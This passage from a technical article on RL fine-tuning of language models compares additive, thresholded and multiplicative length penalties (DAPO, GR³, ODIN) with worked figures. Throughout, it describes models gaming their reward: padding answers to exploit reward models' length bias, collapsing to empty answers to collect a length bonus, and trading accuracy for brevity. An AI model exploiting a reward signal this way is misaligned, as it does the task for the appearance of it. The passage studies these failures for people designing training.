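Replacing an unfinished answer's score with a fixed −1 penalizes it only if finished answers score higher than −1, and some do not. One finished summary from the SFT model in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* scored −3.4, so under this rule the model would have received a higher reward for never stopping. A value of −10 is below the lowest scores the paper lists for its reward models, which averaged between −3.0 and −5.5 depending on the model's size. Subtracting 1.0 always lowers the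 score, but the result still includes the undefined score. The reward models in that paper had standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9, so a penalty of 1.0 can be hidden by ordinary variation in the scores.

A length cap without a penalty for reaching it does not teach a model to stop. Singhal and colleagues mention no such penalty in their WebGPT training, and the trained model wrote well past the cap at test time.

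A third option, besides scoring a truncated answer or penalizing it, is to leave it out of the update. *DAPO* calls this overlong filtering and argues that a penalty adds noise. A chain of reasoning can be sound but unfinished, and penalizing it may lead the model away from valid steps. The drawback of filtering is that the model gets no signal to finish sooner.

### Results with a learned reward

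There is little direct evidence for PPO with a reward model, and it is mostly discouraging. In a footnote, Singhal and colleagues report trying a scalar penalty that applied only past a length threshold. They saw convergence failures similar to those of their linear penalty, with the reward not rising during training. The linear penalty had failed on WebGPT and Stack but worked on RLCD. They give neither the size of the thresholded penalty nor the threshold, so the failures could be due to badly chosen values or to the form of the penalty itself. They add that stricter versions of these constraints generally hampered convergence.

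One experiment omitted long answers from PPO training. Whenever an answer exceeded a length threshold, the code replaced it with another answer drawn at random from the same batch, so PPO made no update on the long one. This works like overlong filtering with a far lower limit. The threshold was the SFT model's average length, rounded, plus 24 tokens to keep training stable, which gives 124 tokens on WebGPT, 224 on Stack and 74 on RLCD.

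Penalizing only overlong answers worked on WebGPT. Answers averaged 127 tokens, against 100 for the SFT model and 230 for plain PPO. Simulated judges preferred them to plain PPO's answers 48% of the time, a difference from 50% that was not statistically significant. They preferred the SFT model's answers to plain PPO's 42% of the time. The average length was almost at the threshold, as expected from the incentive. The average reward was −0.13, so this run achieved a little under half of plain PPO's reward gain. The runs on Stack and RLCD failed to converge.

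Singhal and colleagues read such failures as a sign of how much PPO depends on length. That explains why a limit hurts in general, but not why some runs failed and others didn't. The omission run converged on WebGPT, where length accounted for nearly all of PPO's reward gain, but not on Stack, where about half of the gain had nothing to do with length. The thresholds may better explain which runs failed. The SFT model's measured average on RLCD was 59 tokens, only 15 below the limit, and Stack answers tended to run on toward the cap once PPO began. If many answers in a batch of 64 exceeded the limit, the batch would have filled up with copies of the short ones, leaving PPO few distinct answers to compare. Nobody has tested this explanation, and raising the threshold on those two datasets would be the obvious test.

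The linear penalty converged only on RLCD and the omission rule only on WebGPT, so these runs don't show that leaving short answers unpenalized makes training more stable.

### Results with checkable answers

Evidence from tasks with a checker is more plentiful and concerns reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. *DAPO* measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students with 30 problems a year, averaged over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Adding overlong filtering raised this to 36%, then changing PPO's step limit raised it to 38%, and adding the ramp raised it to 41%.

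The ramp's three-point gain is weak evidence because it amounts to about one problem out of 30. In later reruns listed in verl's documentation, the recipe that scored 41% in the paper scored 44%, and another configuration went from 42% to 50%. According to the same documentation, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it overlaps with the ramp, so the ramp's gain may not be a gain on top of filtering.

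Li and colleagues tested a much stricter threshold, also with GRPO and a checker. They used a truncation method from earlier work that gives a correct answer over the length limit no more credit than a wrong one. They compared it with plain GRPO after 800 training steps on AIME 2024 and on MATH500, a set of 500 generally easier problems.

| | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
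|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |

On the easier problems, the limit cut length by at least half with almost no loss in score. On the competition problems, it lowered scores by 6 to 8 points. The comparison does not name its base model, but the figures match the paper's runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 30.0 on AIME 2024 before training. If that was the base model, the stricter limit lost about three quarters of GRPO's gain.

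The lengths on AIME ended up 15 to 20% below each limit, close to where the incentive would put them. The MATH500 result is more surprising, because the 8,000-token limit halved the average length even though plain GRPO's answers already averaged only 5,788 tokens. Part of the drop probably comes from cutting a few very long answers that had pulled up the average. The rest suggests that a model under pressure on long problems learns to be brief on short ones too, even though the reward below the threshold is unchanged.

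### Why one threshold suits some prompts and not others

A limit of 4,000 tokens is about 70% of plain GRPO's average answer length on MATH500 and about 30% of its average on AIME 2024. On an easy prompt, most correct answers fit under the limit, and the longer ones contain text the model can drop. On a hard prompt, perhaps none fit. If a group of 16 answers contains three correct ones of 9,000 tokens each and the limit is 8,000, truncation gives all 16 a reward of zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If one of the correct answers had been 7,900 tokens long, only it would have been rewarded, and GRPO would have lowered the probability of the other two correct answers along with the wrong ones. The ramp in *DAPO* avoids this for any answer that finishes before the cap, because a correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one.

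Li and colleagues add that the right length also shifts as the model improves, so no constant can track it. They instead compare each answer's length with the lengths of the others in its group. The model writes long answers to a hard prompt, so the group's lengths provide a reference for that prompt.

Several published penalties apply only to overlong answers, and two of them in effect set a threshold for each prompt. For Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI put the threshold halfway between the shortest and longest answers to the prompt. Wrong answers shorter than that lose nothing, and longer ones lose up to 0.5 before weighting. Correct answers below the threshold get a bonus. Training collapsed when Li and colleagues tried this scheme, and they think the cause was that a model could collect the length term without solving the problem.

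The other penalty, from Arora and Zanette's 2025 work on efficient reasoning, applies only to correct answers. It subtracts λ · s((len(y) − mean) / sd), where mean and sd are the mean and standard deviation of the group's lengths, s rises smoothly from 0 to 1, centred on the mean length, and λ is a weight unrelated to the two earlier λs. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, scores held steady on hard problems and fell on easy ones, the reverse of the result with a fixed limit. For the two weights they tried, AIME 2024 scores stayed at 41.4 and 41.3, while MATH500 scores fell to 76.0 and 60.5, with answers of around 1,300 tokens.

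They trace the damage to the division by sd. On an easy prompt, the model's answers are all of similar length, so sd is small. If it is 20 tokens, an answer 40 tokens above the mean is two standard deviations above it and loses 0.38λ more than an average answer. On a hard prompt with an sd of 2,000, an answer 40 tokens above the mean loses only 0.005λ more. The model therefore learns to shorten easy answers until they leave out necessary steps. Dividing by the group's mean length avoids this, since the mean does not shrink toward zero as answers become uniform. Li and colleagues based their own multiplicative penalty on this approach.

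A threshold set relative to a group lacks some advantages of a fixed one. Roughly half of every group lies above its own mean, so the penalty keeps pushing toward shorter answers even when all of them are already short. A group threshold also doesn't cap length, because if a reward model pushes every answer to twice its length, the mean doubles too. And PPO can run with only one answer per prompt, which leaves no group to compare against. A developer could instead use the SFT model's average length on each prompt, a finer version of the dataset-wide averages that Singhal and colleagues used to set their thresholds.

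## What changes if length multiplies the reward instead?

The penalties described so far subtract something from the reward. A multiplicative penalty scales it:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) · S(len(y))

This method multiplies the reward R by S, a factor that falls as the answer gets longer and usually lies between 0 and 1. The penalty for extra text therefore depends on the answer's reward. If another 100 tokens lower S from 0.8 to 0.7, an answer with a reward of 1.0 loses 0.1, an answer with a reward of 0.1 loses 0.01, and an answer with a reward of 0 loses nothing. The longer version scores higher only if the extra text raises R by more than a seventh.

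### Negative scores reverse the penalty

Scaling works as a penalty only when rewards are positive, and reward models often return negative scores. The SFT model's answers in the WebGPT runs averaged −0.45. Suppose the model pads such an answer without changing its score, and the multiplier S drops from 1 to 0.5. The reward rises from −0.45 to −0.225, which PPO treats as an improvement. Worse answers gain more from padding, so an answer that scores −4 would gain 2 points from the same drop in S.

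Rewards from a checker can be negative too. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format. They added a length bonus only to correct answers, which avoided the problem. If they had multiplied the whole reward by a factor that falls with length, longer wrong answers would have been penalised less. Normalising rewards by subtracting the mean puts roughly half the batch below zero, even if no score was negative before, so a developer has to multiply before normalising.

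Adding a constant c to make every score positive leaves a problem, because c also changes the strength of the length penalty. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but a multiplicative penalty is sensitive to it. If a short answer has R = 0.5 and S = 1, and a long answer has R = 1.0 and S = 0.8, the long one wins, 0.8 to 0.5. Adding 10 to both values of R makes the short one win, 10.5 to 8.8, because the constant adds a length term, c · S, that gets stronger as c grows.

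### Scoring against a reference answer

Li and colleagues dealt with both problems by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt:

R(x, y) = s(R_raw(x, y) − R_raw(x, y_ref))

R_raw is the reward model's own score, and s is the sigmoid function, s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Any constant offset in the raw scores cancels in the subtraction. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so R is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer beats the reference.

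In the WebGPT illustration, if the short answer is the reference, its reward becomes 0.5 and the long answer's becomes 0.67. If S is 1 for the short answer and 0.5 for the long one, the long answer's reward drops to 0.33, below the short answer's 0.5, as the developer intended.

The sigmoid also changes the scale. It shrinks the raw gap between the two answers from 0.70 to 0.17, so an unchanged β would hold the model about four times as tightly to the SFT model. Because the sigmoid flattens out, further improvement barely raises R once answers are far better than the reference. Going from level with the reference to one point above it raises R by 0.23, while going from four points above to five raises it by only 0.01.

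### The argument against adding

Li and colleagues call their method Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. They argue that under an additive penalty, R′ = R + λ · S, where S is the length term and λ sets its strength, a model can raise R′ just by writing less, even if it does the task no better.

GRPO makes this shortcut worse. Suppose 16 answers to a hard problem are all wrong, so R = 0 for each. Under the additive rule, their rewards differ only because of length. After GRPO's normalisation, even a tiny λ produces full-sized advantages, and the whole update trains the model to write shorter answers to a problem that it may need more tokens to solve. Under the multiplicative rule, all 16 rewards stay at zero, so the length term has no effect on the update.

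For groups with mixed rewards, the two rules differ in how they weight the length signal. Write μ_R and μ_S for the group averages of R and S. Under the additive rule, an answer's distance from the group average is

(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)

The length part has the same weight, λ, for every answer. For the multiplicative rule, split S into its average and the deviation from it, which gives R · S = μ_S · R + R(S − μ_S). Subtracting the group average of R · S then leaves

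μ_S(R − μ_R) + R(S − μ_S) − σ_RS

The first term is the quality signal, scaled by a number that is the same for the whole group. The second is the length signal, weighted by R. The last, σ_RS, is the covariance of R and S, which is also the same for every answer and only centres the result. If two answers have rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and S is 0.1 above average for both, brevity adds 0.09 to the good answer and 0.01 to the poor one. An additive rule with λ = 1 would add 0.1 to both.

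When rewards are exactly 0 or 1, Li and colleagues show that multiplying is equivalent to a gated additive penalty, which applies only to correct answers. The Arora and Zanette penalty from the previous section is of this kind, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) presents it as a product, with a correct answer earning 1 − α · f(len) and a wrong one 0. Multiplying offers an advantage over a gated penalty when the reward is continuous, as it is with a reward model, because there is then no obvious threshold above which to apply the penalty.

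### Trading accuracy for brevity

Multiplying the reward by a length factor S keeps a model from earning reward for worthless answers just because they are short, but the model can still gain by giving up some quality for shorter answers. Liu and colleagues trained with the Arora and Zanette penalty and saw accuracy fall at first while the total reward rose, even though the penalty was gated. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct and S averages 0.6, so the expected reward is 0.48. If accuracy falls to 70% while S rises to 0.8, the expected reward rises to 0.56.

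How much accuracy a model would give up depends on how steeply S falls. GR³ uses

S = 1 / (1 + α · len / mean)

where "mean" is the average length of the answers in the group. The table gives S at the two values of α that Li and colleagues used in their main runs, 0.33 for mathematics and code and 0.00133 for chat, and at the largest value in their ablation.

| Length relative to group mean | α = 0.00133 | α = 0.33 | α = 1 |
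|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.9993 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 0.9987 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Twice | 0.9973 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Four times | 0.9947 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

At α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%, so the longer answer needs a 25% higher reward to match the shorter one. A checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so a shorter correct answer always scores higher than a longer one, and any correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. A correct answer of half the average length gets 14% more than one of average length. A model that halves its length from the average therefore gains as long as its chance of being right falls by less than about 12% of its current value. At α = 1, it would gain even if that chance fell by almost 25%.

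The formula includes the average length, so a group of answers cannot raise its rewards by all getting shorter. Only answers shorter than the group's average gain. But the penalty depends on relative length, so each extra token matters more when answers are short. On a prompt whose answers average 20 tokens, 20 extra tokens are penalized as much as 1,000 extra tokens on a prompt whose answers average 1,000.

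### Results with a learned reward

Li and colleagues tested GR³ alongside the plain GRPO runs that doubled the length of Qwen3's answers, using the same Skywork reward model. They trained the non-reasoning versions of both models for 400 steps, with β = 0.001 and eight answers per prompt. The prompts came from a public collection of human preference data. The table gives the score, with average tokens in brackets.

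| | Arena-Hard-Auto, 4B | Arena-Hard-Auto, 8B | AlpacaEval, 4B | AlpacaEval, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 77.2 (1,171) | 40.1 (737) | 50.2 (778) |
| GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 90.6 (2,343) | 33.9 (1,993) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 92.8 (1,178) | 44.1 (859) | 55.8 (765) |

With GR³, the 8B model gained 15.6 points on Arena-Hard-Auto with almost no change in length, while plain GRPO gained 13.4 points at twice the length. GR³ raised the 4B model's AlpacaEval score by 4 points, while plain GRPO lowered it.

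Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and such judges may favour long answers, but that bias cannot explain these results. Li and colleagues did not correct Arena-Hard-Auto for length, so any such bias there would have helped plain GRPO. On AlpacaEval they used the length-controlled win rate, which is statistically adjusted to try to remove the judge's preference for length. The adjustment probably explains part of the difference in the 4B model's results after plain GRPO, when it gained 19 points on one benchmark and lost 6 on the other.

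The effect is surprisingly strong given how small α is. At α = 0.00133, an answer twice the average length loses only 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. The sigmoid may explain this. For an answer level with the reference, a gain of 0.003 in the raw score makes up for doubling the length. The gain has to be 0.08 for an answer four points ahead of the reference and 0.77 for one six points ahead. Beyond about 6.6 points, no gain is enough, because R cannot exceed 1. If training pushed most answers well past the reference, the raw-score gain needed to offset extra length would have risen steadily without any change in α.

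This fits Li and colleagues' observation that GR³'s answers grew longer and then shorter, while plain GRPO's kept growing. They interpret this to mean that the method improves quality first and removes redundant text once the gains level off.

If rewards were close to 1, though, weighting the length signal by R would hardly matter, and subtracting 0.00133 · len / mean should have worked about as well. One experiment is evidence against this. Li and colleagues turned their factor into a subtraction that applied only when R exceeded a threshold, and tried several thresholds with the learned reward. Every version earned less task reward than plain GRPO and wrote shorter answers than the model had before training. They blame the jump at the threshold, where an answer scoring just above it gets the full penalty and one just below gets none. Testing a subtraction of the same size without a threshold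 would separate the effect of the jump from the effect of multiplying.

### The additive sweep

The broadest evidence for multiplying is Li and colleagues' sweep of additive penalties at several values of λ. At each value, length fell quickly and task reward deteriorated, while the multiplicative run kept improving. The paper doesn't name the task, so the results may not apply to learned rewards.

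Their conclusion that this happens for any λ is also too strong. As λ approaches zero, GRPO with an additive penalty approaches plain GRPO, except in groups where every answer has the same reward. Additive penalties have worked elsewhere, including the ungated ramp in *DAPO* and Singhal and colleagues' linear penalty on RLCD.

Other teams have nonetheless reported the same failure. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a fixed additive penalty to train a model that reasons about a user's input and then proposes a query. For a while, the model produced queries directly, with little visible reasoning, and its outputs were short and informative. As training with the penalty continued, the reasoning disappeared faster than the model could learn to keep its queries tied to the input. The report concludes that producing queries directly is not stable without a quality gate.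 It adds that an output may be short because the request was obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input, and that a token count cannot distinguish the two cases.

*Shorten After You're Right* (2026) describes a stricter gate for tasks with checkable answers. The penalty applies only to correct answers, only once training accuracy is improving steadily, and only when an answer exceeds the shortest correct one by more than a set margin. On logic problems, average length over training fell by 40% and performance rose by 14 points. On mathematics, length fell by 33% with no loss in performance. These results support making the penalty depend on success, either by multiplying or by gating.

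### Choosing α

The ablation of α covers mathematics only, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Li and colleagues changed α and kept everything else fixed.

| | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 16,531 | 83.9 | 5,399 |
| Plain GRPO | 39.6 | 13,054 | 85.6 | 7,138 |
| GR³, α = 0.10 | 43.2 | 10,759 | 88.2 | 3,419 |
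| GR³, α = 0.20 | 45.1 | 10,174 | 88.9 | 2,838 |
| GR³, α = 0.33 | 45.2 | 8,381 | 89.3 | 2,214 |
| GR³, α = 0.50 | 40.5 | 7,923 | 87.1 | 1,705 |
| GR³, α = 1.00 | 34.9 | 6,316 | 83.0 | 848 |

Between α = 0.10 and 0.33, scores changed by at most 2 points while answers became 20 to 35% shorter. Past 0.33 the scores dropped, and at α = 1 the model did slightly worse on MATH500 than before training, with answers of only 848 tokens. This matches the formula's prediction that a high α shortens answers but lowers accuracy. Two-point differences on AIME 2024 are too small to show which α between 0.10 and 0.33 is best.

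Li and colleagues chose 0.33 by a rule that needs no full training runs. They imagine an answer that has the highest reward in its group, R_max, and exactly the average length. The penalty should not push that answer below the group's average, since GRPO would then make the model less likely to write it. The condition is

R_max / (1 + α) ≥ average of R · S over the group

Suppose 15 of 16 answers are correct at 800 tokens each, and one is wrong at 4,000 tokens, so the average length is 1,000. At α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length would earn 0.752, above the group's average reward of 0.742, so the condition holds. At α = 0.5, it would earn 0.667, below the group's average of 0.670, so the condition fails. α is set by measuring, early in training, how often groups meet the condition at several values, and then keeping the largest value at which almost all do, for example 99.9%.

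The rule protects a typical good answer but not every one. Li and colleagues prove that no value of α could protect them all when most of the group is correct, because the longest correct answer has to fall below the average of the rest. When every answer in the group is correct, even the weaker condition fails unless all the lengths are identical, so they discard those groups. For open-ended tasks, Weng and colleagues instead give extra weight to answers that are above average in quality and shorter than the average of that better set. They never penalise a good answer for being long, so length can change how strongly training favours an answer but not whether it does.

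Developers who use a reward model have less evidence for choosing α. The chat value is about 250 times smaller than the mathematics value, and the ablation does not measure how sensitive the chat results are to α.

### A target length inside the multiplier

Other multiplicative penalties use a fixed length in place of a group average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, trained models to play characters with private goals in negotiations and other conversations. They used a variant of GRPO called AMPO. A larger language model scored how close the character was to its goal before and after each reply. They scaled the change to lie between −1 and 1 and then shifted it to lie between 0 and 1, which removes negative rewards without a reference answer. They multiplied the result by

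S = ½ · [clip(−(len − 250) / 75, −1, 1) + 1]

where clip holds its first argument between −1 and 1. The factor is 1 for replies of up to 175 tokens, falls in a straight line to 0.5 at 250, and reaches 0 at 325. They call 250 the target length, but a reply of that length has already lost half its reward. Replies beyond 325 tokens all earn nothing, however good they are, so if a whole group runs over, the reward gives the model no reason to prefer one to another.

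A reply in the wrong format receives −2, and the length factor does not apply to it. Applying the factor would have cancelled this penalty for any such reply longer than 325 tokens.

With Qwen2.5-7B, removing the length factor raised the average from 647 to 1,617 tokens per turn, including the reasoning before the reply. The goal score, out of 10, fell from 8.95 to 8.64 on the standard test and from 7.85 to 7.56 on a harder one. The same change under plain GRPO lengthened output from 905 to 1,705 tokens and lowered the standard score, but raised the harder score from 7.44 to 7.56. The factor clearly controls length, but its effect on quality is small and not always positive. Wang and colleagues also report that AMPO used about a third fewer tokens than GRPO, but both runs had the length factor, so the saving comes from other parts of the method.

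Moderate changes to the settings made little difference. A target of 200 cut the average reply to 566 tokens, and a gentler slope, with 100 in place of 75, cut it to 606. With the gentler slope, the penalty grows more slowly with length but starts at 150 tokens instead of 175. Goal scores changed by at most 0.15. The experiment did not include an additive penalty, so it does not show whether multiplying was necessary.

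Some developers combine the two forms. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that transcribes document pages, where the length of a correct transcript is known. A length factor reduces the credit for content when the output is much longer or much shorter than the reference, and the developers also subtract a penalty for overlong output. They use only the factor for short output, because a subtraction could let an empty transcript score higher than one that covers half the page. They add 250 characters to the lengths they compare so that a small difference on a short page does not trigger the factor, an adjustment that GR³ does not make.

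### Moving the idea to PPO

ICML, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, accepted Li and colleagues' paper for 2026. But the people who designed the method also ran the experiments, and no outside group appears to have published a replication with a learned reward.

PPO may sample only one answer per prompt, so GR³ could use the SFT model's average length as its reference instead of the group average. That reference would stay fixed during training, so the model could raise its reward by making all its answers shorter. The group average prevents this because it moves with the model's answer lengths.

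PPO would also have to apply the penalty at the end of the answer, because the size of the penalty depends on the reward model's score, which is available only when the answer is complete. The value model would have to learn how quality and length combine before PPO could assign the penalty to the tokens that caused it. With an additive penalty, the value model only has to predict the sum of the score and the penalty.

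## How is the coefficient chosen, and what happens when it is wrong?

In the penalized reward R(x, y) − α · len(y), α is measured in reward per token, so a suitable value depends on the reward model's scale, which varies with the preference data and the length of training. Singhal and colleagues trained three reward models from the same base model. During plain PPO, average reward rose by 0.005 per token of added average length on WebGPT, 0.013 on Stack and 0.031 on RLCD. An α of 0.01 would have more than cancelled the gain from length on WebGPT but removed only about a third of it on RLCD.

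### The slope of reward against length

One way to set α is to measure how fast the reward rises with length and subtract that much. The penalised reward has no linear relationship with length when its covariance with length is zero:

Cov(R − α · len, len) = Cov(R, len) − α · Var(len) = 0, so α = Cov(R, len) / Var(len)

Covariance measures how two quantities vary together, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance of reward and length divided by the variance of length is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of reward against length, which equals ρσ/σ_len.

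Suppose the SFT model writes four answers to a prompt, with lengths of 60, 80, 120 and 140 tokens and rewards of −0.7, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.3. A straight line fitted to reward against length has a slope of 0.005 per token. Subtracting 0.005 per token changes the rewards to −1.0, −0.9, −0.9 and −1.0, which have no linear trend with length. The two medium-length answers now score highest because the original rewards levelled off as length increased, and a linear penalty can't correct for that curve.

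In practice, estimating the slope takes many prompts with several answers each, and the estimate should compare answers only within a prompt. It also needs a strong correlation between reward and length to be precise. With 64 answers, the standard error is about 12% of the slope at WebGPT's correlation of 0.72. At 0.10, the average size of the correlation that Fein and colleagues measured in newer reward models, the standard error is larger than the slope.

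The slope also drifts during training. If the reward levels off at some length, the slope falls as answers pass that length, and an α measured on the SFT model becomes too high. This drift limits corrections that fit the slope once and subtract it before PPO starts. If most answers reach the generation cap, as they did on Stack, their lengths barely vary and the slope estimate is mostly noise.

Removing the whole slope assumes that none of the extra reward for longer answers was justified. In the test data for *ODIN*'s reward models, the longer answer was preferred in 66% of pairs, and some of those answers were presumably better because they contained more. The slope is therefore a reasonable starting point in a search for α, but the best value may well be lower.

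Singhal and colleagues' penalty of σ/N per token matches the slope of reward against length only by coincidence. If the standard deviation of length were half of N on all three datasets, their penalty would remove 69% of the slope on WebGPT, 75% on RLCD and 91% on Stack.

### Break-even values and what happened

Extending the earlier WebGPT break-even calculation to all three datasets gives another estimate of how large the penalty could be for each. The break-even σ is the break-even α multiplied by N.

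| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in mean reward, SFT to PPO | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Growth in mean length (tokens) | 130 | 35 | 54 |
| Break-even α | 0.0054 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| N | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Break-even σ | 0.54 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Result with the linear penalty | No convergence | Converged at 72 tokens | No convergence |

If σ had been about 1 on every dataset, the penalty would have cancelled the gain from length on WebGPT but only part of it on RLCD and Stack. That matches the failure on WebGPT and the success on RLCD, but not the result on Stack, which had the highest break-even σ and where about half of plain PPO's reward gain did not come from length.

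Singhal and colleagues do not report σ, but their reward-scaling runs give a rough idea of its size, because dividing every reward by σ acts like multiplying β by σ. On WebGPT, the run with divided rewards ended at 128 tokens and a reward of −0.05, close to the 120 tokens and −0.06 of the run with triple the usual β. That suggests a σ of 2 or 3, several times the break-even value. On Stack, the run with divided rewards kept slightly more reward than the run with triple β, so σ was probably below 3 and close to break-even. On RLCD it kept less, which points to a σ above 3, about twice the break-even value. By this estimate, the penalty was heavier on RLCD than on Stack relative to the break-even value, and the RLCD run was the one that converged. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two runs per dataset.

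The generation cap makes the Stack result even harder to explain. Training capped Stack answers at 256 tokens, so with N = 200 the penalty could subtract at most 0.28σ. On RLCD, with a cap of 156 tokens and N = 50, it could subtract up to 2.12σ. Singhal and colleagues also saw similar patterns with other values of N, which further suggests that the penalty's strength was not the only cause of the failures.

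Some failures may have happened by chance. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, which used a GRPO variant and checkable answers, one run with a length penalty broke down after the probabilities computed during generation and training suddenly stopped matching. A second run with the same settings finished normally.

On RLCD, where the penalty worked, answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 59 for the SFT model and 94 for plain PPO. The penalized run kept 73% of plain PPO's reward gain with 37% of its growth in length. Simulated judges preferred its answers to plain PPO's only 44% of the time, a statistically significant loss, though the SFT model did worse at 37%. These judges may favour longer answers, so the 44% could understate the quality of the shorter ones.

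### *ODIN*'s search for α

In *ODIN*, Chen and colleagues ran a much larger search. They started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and trained a reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. They then ran PPO for 702 steps on 7,494 prompts. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with Vicuna-7B's on 300 open-ended prompts, rating each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the answer shown first. Vicuna-7B's answers averaged 220 tokens.

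They tried four values of α for PPO. The table shows how much each value subtracts from the reward of a 220-token answer, and how much more it subtracts for an answer a fifth longer. The last column gives the factor by which the penalty alone changes the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one, calculated from the exact solution of the PPO objective at β = 0.01, one of the values in their search.

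| α | Cost of 220 tokens | Extra cost of 264 tokens | Factor on the odds of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.011 | 0.0022 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.022 | 0.0044 | 0.64 |
| 0.0005 | 0.11 | 0.022 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.044 | 0.01 |

In theory, the grid therefore runs from a weak penalty to a strong one. Its highest value is less than a fifth of the break-even α for WebGPT, but the two reward models have different scales, so this does not mean the penalty was weaker.

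Chen and colleagues also varied the learning rate, PPO's limit on each step, β, the reward-clipping threshold and the number of answers collected before each round of updates. These five settings alone give 324 combinations, and they tested the length penalty in fewer runs because computing time was limited. The penalty improved scores at a given length, but they found no simple rule for tuning all the settings together.

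The settings interacted. With reward clipping off, a tighter step limit raised scores at a given length by about 2.5 points. With clipping on, limits of 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2. For answers near Vicuna-7B's length, the value of β mattered a good deal without clipping and very little with it. A sweep of α with everything else fixed therefore finds the best α for those settings only, and changing the clipping threshold afterwards may change the best value.

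### Too weak, too strong, or not learning at all

A bad coefficient can show up in the training curves if the code logs the reward model's score separately from the penalty. The table shows the pattern to expect in each case, although real curves are noisier.

| | Reward model's score | Score minus penalty | Answer length | Quality on a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty too weak | Rises | Rises | Keeps rising | Flat or falling |
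| Convergence failure | Flat | Flat | Little change, or erratic | Flat |
| Length collapse | Falls | Rises | Falls steeply | Falls |

A penalty that is too weak is easy to miss because the reward can still rise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on reinforcement learning for language models, describes runs in which the reward rose and the answers were often correct, but kept getting longer for no gain. The fix was to average the loss within each answer first, so that long answers didn't count for more just because they had more tokens, with a hard length cap as a backstop. A developer who sees lengths climb should check this averaging before raising α, because a larger penalty would only mask the cause.

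Weak length control can also lead models to repeat themselves. According to the same notes, this happens when the reward favours surface features such as length and β is too small to keep the model near its starting point. The recommended fixes include a β of at least 0.005, though that number, like α, depends on the reward scale. Detecting the problem requires a separate judge that is not used in training.

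For models that reason before answering, tracking the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately helps. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), the reasoning stayed about as long as before in a run without a length penalty, while the visible answer grew rapidly. With the penalty, both grew together and the answers stayed shorter. Total length alone would not have shown that the model trained without the penalty was padding its answers.

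In Singhal and colleagues' successful runs without a penalty, the reward model's score rose, and the KL divergence usually fell in the second half of training as the KL term drew the model back toward the SFT model. If a run fails to converge and its score never rises, lowering α is a sensible first test. Repeating the run is another, since one run failed and then succeeded when repeated with the same settings.

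**Length collapse.** Shortening an answer always reduces the length penalty, but its effect on quality is uncertain and may not show at first. Early in training, a model can cut padding without making its answers worse. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* describes how, on problems with checkable answers, accuracy later drops sharply once answers are shorter than the model needs to solve them. A penalty that looks harmless early in a run can therefore ruin the rest of it.

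In *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models trained using GRPO with a linear penalty on every token collapsed toward extremely short answers, and training became unstable. The penalty was w · (len(y) − B) / B, where B is a target length and w is a weight, so an empty answer earned a bonus of w. Suppose a model writes answers of length B and gets 45% of them right, with 1 point for each correct answer. Its average reward is 0.45, so once w exceeds 0.45 it would earn more by writing nothing. Liu, Zhao and colleagues fixed this by setting the penalty to zero for answers shorter than B, which removes the bonus for an empty answer.

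A developer can also penalise short answers directly. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which used GRPO to train models that imitate human users, compares each reply's length with that of the real user's reply. Replies within a tolerance band get no penalty. Outside the band, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance from it, with more weight on replies that are too short, up to a cap of 0.25 or 0.40 depending on the domain. The coefficients were chosen by inspecting the SFT model's replies. This method needs a real reply for every prompt, and most preference datasets could offer only the preferred answer.

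Answers can get shorter for reasons other than the length penalty, so falling length does not prove that the penalty is too strong. In one run in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length*, answers shortened and test scores fell with no length penalty. The cause was making many updates from each batch of answers, and lengths grew again when each batch was used for only one update. The analysis in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that PPO itself can also affect length. When the GAE setting λ is below 1, PPO favours shorter answers if the reward is positive and longer answers if it is negative. With λ = 1, PPO may favour shorter answers whether or not they are correct.

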